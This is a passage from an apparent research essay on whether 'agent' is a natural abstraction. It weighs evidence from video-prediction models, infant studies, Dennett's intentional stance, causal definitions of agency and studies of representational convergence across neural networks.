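A single experiment can support the first three premises at most. Hein and Diepold's video transformer predicts that agents will stick with an object and take short routes. But it may make the first prediction by finding the object that the agent last touched, and its training included the agent's position in a world where little else moved. Large multimodal models are trained on data that covers far more of the world, but that data also includes people's descriptions of it.

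The fourth premise separates two versions of the hypothesis, which a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the "useful" and "unique" abstraction hypotheses. On the useful version, concepts like "agent" help with prediction, but other concepts might help as much. On the unique version, good learners end up with the same concepts. The commenter accepts only the useful version and cites competing scientific schools as evidence against the unique one. One model's success can support the useful version, but support for the unique version requires many unrelated successes.

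### What a failure shows

When a model fails, the hypothesis may be false, but the model may also have had too little data, been too small or taken a poor test. How much weight a failure deserves depends on how likely it was in either case:

odds that "agent" is natural after a failure = odds before it × P(failure, if natural) / P(failure, if not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small network trained on the benchmark's clips would fail Woodward's test 80% of the time if "agent" is a natural abstraction and 95% of the time if it isn't. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should lower that only to about 46% after seeing a failure. For a large network trained on years of varied video and given a well-controlled test, the failure rates might be 20% and 80%, and a failure should lower the same 50% to 20%. The published failures on the infant benchmarks seem much closer to the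 first case.

Researchers can check each explanation separately:

| Possible reason for a failure | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Too little or too uniform data | Accuracy rises with added clips that separate the object from its location and its distance |
| Too small or unsuitable a model | Another model passes after training on the same clips |
| A poor test | The model also misses obvious violations in the same scenes, or a readout finds the goal despite a score at chance |
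| "Agent" is not a natural abstraction | Varied models still lack the concept but predict agents' behaviour well in new situations |

The last row would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than any number of low scores, because a poor predictor may not have learned enough. If a model predicted behaviour as well as a goal-based planner, including after a swap or the removal of a wall, and nobody could recover a goal from its internal activity, goals would not be necessary for good prediction. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that some information about the goal must be present wherever the theorem's conditions hold. Such a model would therefore suggest either that the conditions don't hold for real agents, or that the information was there in a form too complicated for the readout.

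### What a success shows

A success also has several possible explanations. The model may have learned the concept, been given it as a label or used a shortcut. If a label makes success almost certain whether or not "agent" is a natural abstraction, success is almost no evidence either way. The planning models' near-perfect scores therefore provide hardly any evidence about what a learner would discover.

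Shortcuts are harder to rule out because there is no complete list of them. Each control rules out only one. Swapping the objects, for instance, rules out the shortcut "the agent repeats its old movement". Success is more convincing when the tests are varied and share no simple cue. For example, a model might correctly predict a hand's choice after a swap, a person's route after someone moves a table, and a self-moving triangle's choice between two shapes, but not form the same expectations about a rod or a pushed ball. A separate shortcut could explain each result, but together the shortcuts would be more complicated than a concept of an agent.

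Even a convincing success would show only that the learner tested could acquire the concept "agent" from the data it was trained on. That result would still hold if other learners failed, but their failures would count against the claim that good predictors generally acquire the concept.

### Infants, evolution and random starting weights

Infants' expectations about agents show that the concept of an agent is useful to at least one species, but not that an individual can learn it from observation. If these expectations evolved, selection built them up over many generations, and one infant's experience may be far too limited to teach them. Studies of older infants can't easily separate inheritance from learning, since every infant has both inherited traits and experience to learn from.

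Evidence from word learning has the same limitation. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, they must already have almost entirely worked out what words might refer to. That seems right, but the argument works equally well if some of the categories are inborn.

If infants' expectations about agents evolved, "agent" could still be a natural abstraction. Natural selection also fits organisms to the world, and Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in many kinds of optimised system. But selection favours survival rather than accurate prediction. An animal that treats every rustle as a predator wastes some energy, while one that misses a predator may die, so evolution could favour a concept of agents that is too broad.

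A network that starts with random weights has no inherited expectations about agents. If it learns to expect goals from unlabelled video, then the video and a general-purpose design are enough to produce that expectation. Researchers can also change the network's training data in ways they can't change an infant's experience. They could remove every clip of a hand reaching for something, or train a copy of the network in a world where agents prefer particular places. If the copy then expects agents to return to places, that expectation comes from the data rather than the design.

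Humans still have some influence on the network, because engineers choose designs that work well on data people have recorded. If the network fails to learn the concept of an agent, infants might still have learned it from richer experience or from their own actions.

### Real patterns and useful fictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating something as an agent, which he called taking the intentional stance, is a way of predicting it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he points out that one could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the effects of the input through all its circuits, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. An opponent does much better by assuming that the computer wants to win and working out a good move for it.

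In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks when such abstractions are real. He compares centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. The two have the same metaphysical status, but the lost sock center has no scientific use. Dennett says centres of gravity are real because they are good abstract objects.

This view supports the idea that goals would be useful to a predictor with limited capacity. However, if being an agent only means fitting a useful pattern, observers who need to predict different things may count different things as agents without any of them being wrong. That fits the "useful" version of the hypothesis better than the "unique" one.

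People also extend the intentional stance very easily. In *Dennett's Ark* (1988), a review of Dennett's work, Philip Johnson-Laird describes a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that bumps into an obstacle, backs away and swims off in another direction. People naturally suppose that it has decided to change course. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that ideas like wanting and thinking are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat doesn't qualify, presumably because a single mechanism already explains everything it does.

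By this standard, most grid-world tests are rather weak. Their agents nearly always pursue a goal the same way, by taking the shortest open route, so a rule about movement explains their behavior almost as well as a goal does. A better test would show an agent getting the same object at different times by climbing, opening a door and asking for help, and then check whether the model predicts another suitable method in a new situation.

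### Agents as systems that would adapt

Some researchers prefer a causal definition. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as something that would choose its behaviour differently if that behaviour had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and because of ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

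0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the mouse a 30% chance of getting the cheese. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse can find this out, it should switch to the left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues criticise definitions of an agent based on how well an objective compresses a system's behaviour. Because these definitions depend only on what a system actually does, they may count a rock as an agent. This seriously challenges the argument from prediction, which also relies on goals being compact summaries of behaviour. A learner that only watches may never be able to tell a system that pursues a result from one that produces it by accident.

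Passive data can contain changes that work like experiments. When the wall disappears in the efficiency test, the agent no longer needs a detour, and the observer can see whether it still takes one. Video of everyday life contains many blocked paths and moved objects, so a predictor could learn a good deal about how agents adapt, even if it never intervenes.

The infant tests still don't exactly match the causal definition. A network trained in many mazes and then frozen would also take the straight path once the wall was removed, but Kenton and colleagues would generally not count it as an agent without its training process. They treat thermostats similarly, because a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Infants and models can predict a frozen network's behaviour well by attributing a goal to it. So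 a model could have infant-like expectations without drawing the boundary around agents where the causal definition does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) again uses predictive accuracy, giving a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is. It objects that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can find an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another that is essentially the same. A continuous measure seems compatible with "agent" being a natural abstraction, since temperature is one and also varies continuously.

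### One concept, several cues or a human category

People may use "agent" for a collection of cues that usually occur together, such as having eyes, starting to move without a push, taking efficient routes and returning to the same object. The networks' results are compatible with this. Several networks predict efficient routes but not preferences. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues' transformer predicted that agents would return to the same object, but on another it did not distinguish self-moving shapes from pushed ones.

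If "agent" is the right natural latent, then once an observer knows that something is an agent, seeing its eyes should add little information about how it moves. But an agent with eyes is probably an animal, so it is likely to rest, eat and flee, none of which a robot vacuum cleaner does. "Animal" or "person" may therefore explain the connections between cues in everyday video better than "agent" does. A model trained to predict such video might then expect hands, but not triangles, to have goals. Infants attribute goals to simple shapes, which suggests that their concept, at least, is broader than "animal".

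The natural concept of an agent could also be broader than the infant one. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview about understanding agency, discusses financial markets and bacteria that find sugar. A concept that covered markets would have little to do with eyes, hands or visible movement. If good predictors converge on that concept, infant-style tests cover only a small part of it, and a model could acquire the infant part without the rest.

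### Whether networks converge, and on what

If "agent" is a natural abstraction, different networks should learn to represent it similarly. Most recent work on convergence discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that models come closer to a shared representation of the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text.

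A common way to measure this compares nearest neighbours. Researchers could give pictures to one network and matching captions to another, and list the *k* items that each network represents as most similar to each item:

alignment = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists / *k*)

If four of the ten nearest neighbours match on average, the alignment is 0.4. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

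Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which suggests that some of the apparent alignment comes from chance correlations. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) cites a finding that agreement on the overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement on nearest neighbours persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead reports that networks share relations across the whole space as well as locally, but that convergence is weaker on measures that require closer agreement on distances. It finds the same pattern in networks for video and text. Different networks may therefore represent the same things as similar, but differ in how similar they represent them to be.

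Models may also be similar for reasons other than a shared picture of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using CKA, a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. That explanation may go too far. Two untrained networks can be alike because neither has changed its input much, and trained networks might share less structure but more meaningful structure. Still, the comparison shows that a high similarity score means little without a score from untrained models to compare it with.

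The same paper finds convergence mainly in the processing of input, and not in the later stages that lead to a decision. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species while their systems for planning and movement differ greatly. If video predictors follow the same pattern, they might represent edges and objects in similar ways, but not goals, which they would have to infer from a longer stretch of behaviour.

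Hardly any of this evidence concerns agents. The closest result is in *Asking without Telling* (2020), which trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, to sort items into subclasses that nobody had defined in advance. Some of these subclasses corresponded to whether a name referred to a person. But both models learned from human text, and a model can represent "Maria" as a person without predicting that Maria will keep reaching for the same cup. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence research has mostly studied static images and language and largely left out models that predict how actions change the world.

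Even a high alignment score between two networks on clips of agents wouldn't show what their shared representation means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that such scores can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which arises when a representation fits more than one thing equally well. For example, if an agent's favourite object were always in its favourite place, two networks that both represented the place would match perfectly, but the score wouldn't show whether they represented the place or the object.

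Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by choosing clips in which goals and movements vary independently. In some, agents would take the same path to different objects, and in others, different paths to the same object. If several unrelated video predictors grouped the clips by object, and their untrained versions didn't, the trained predictors would share more than a description of movement. A stricter test is model stitching, which feeds one network's internal representations into another through a simple learned conversion. If the second network could still predict which object the agent would choose after the objects swapped places, the two networks would represent the agent's goal in nearly interchangeable forms.
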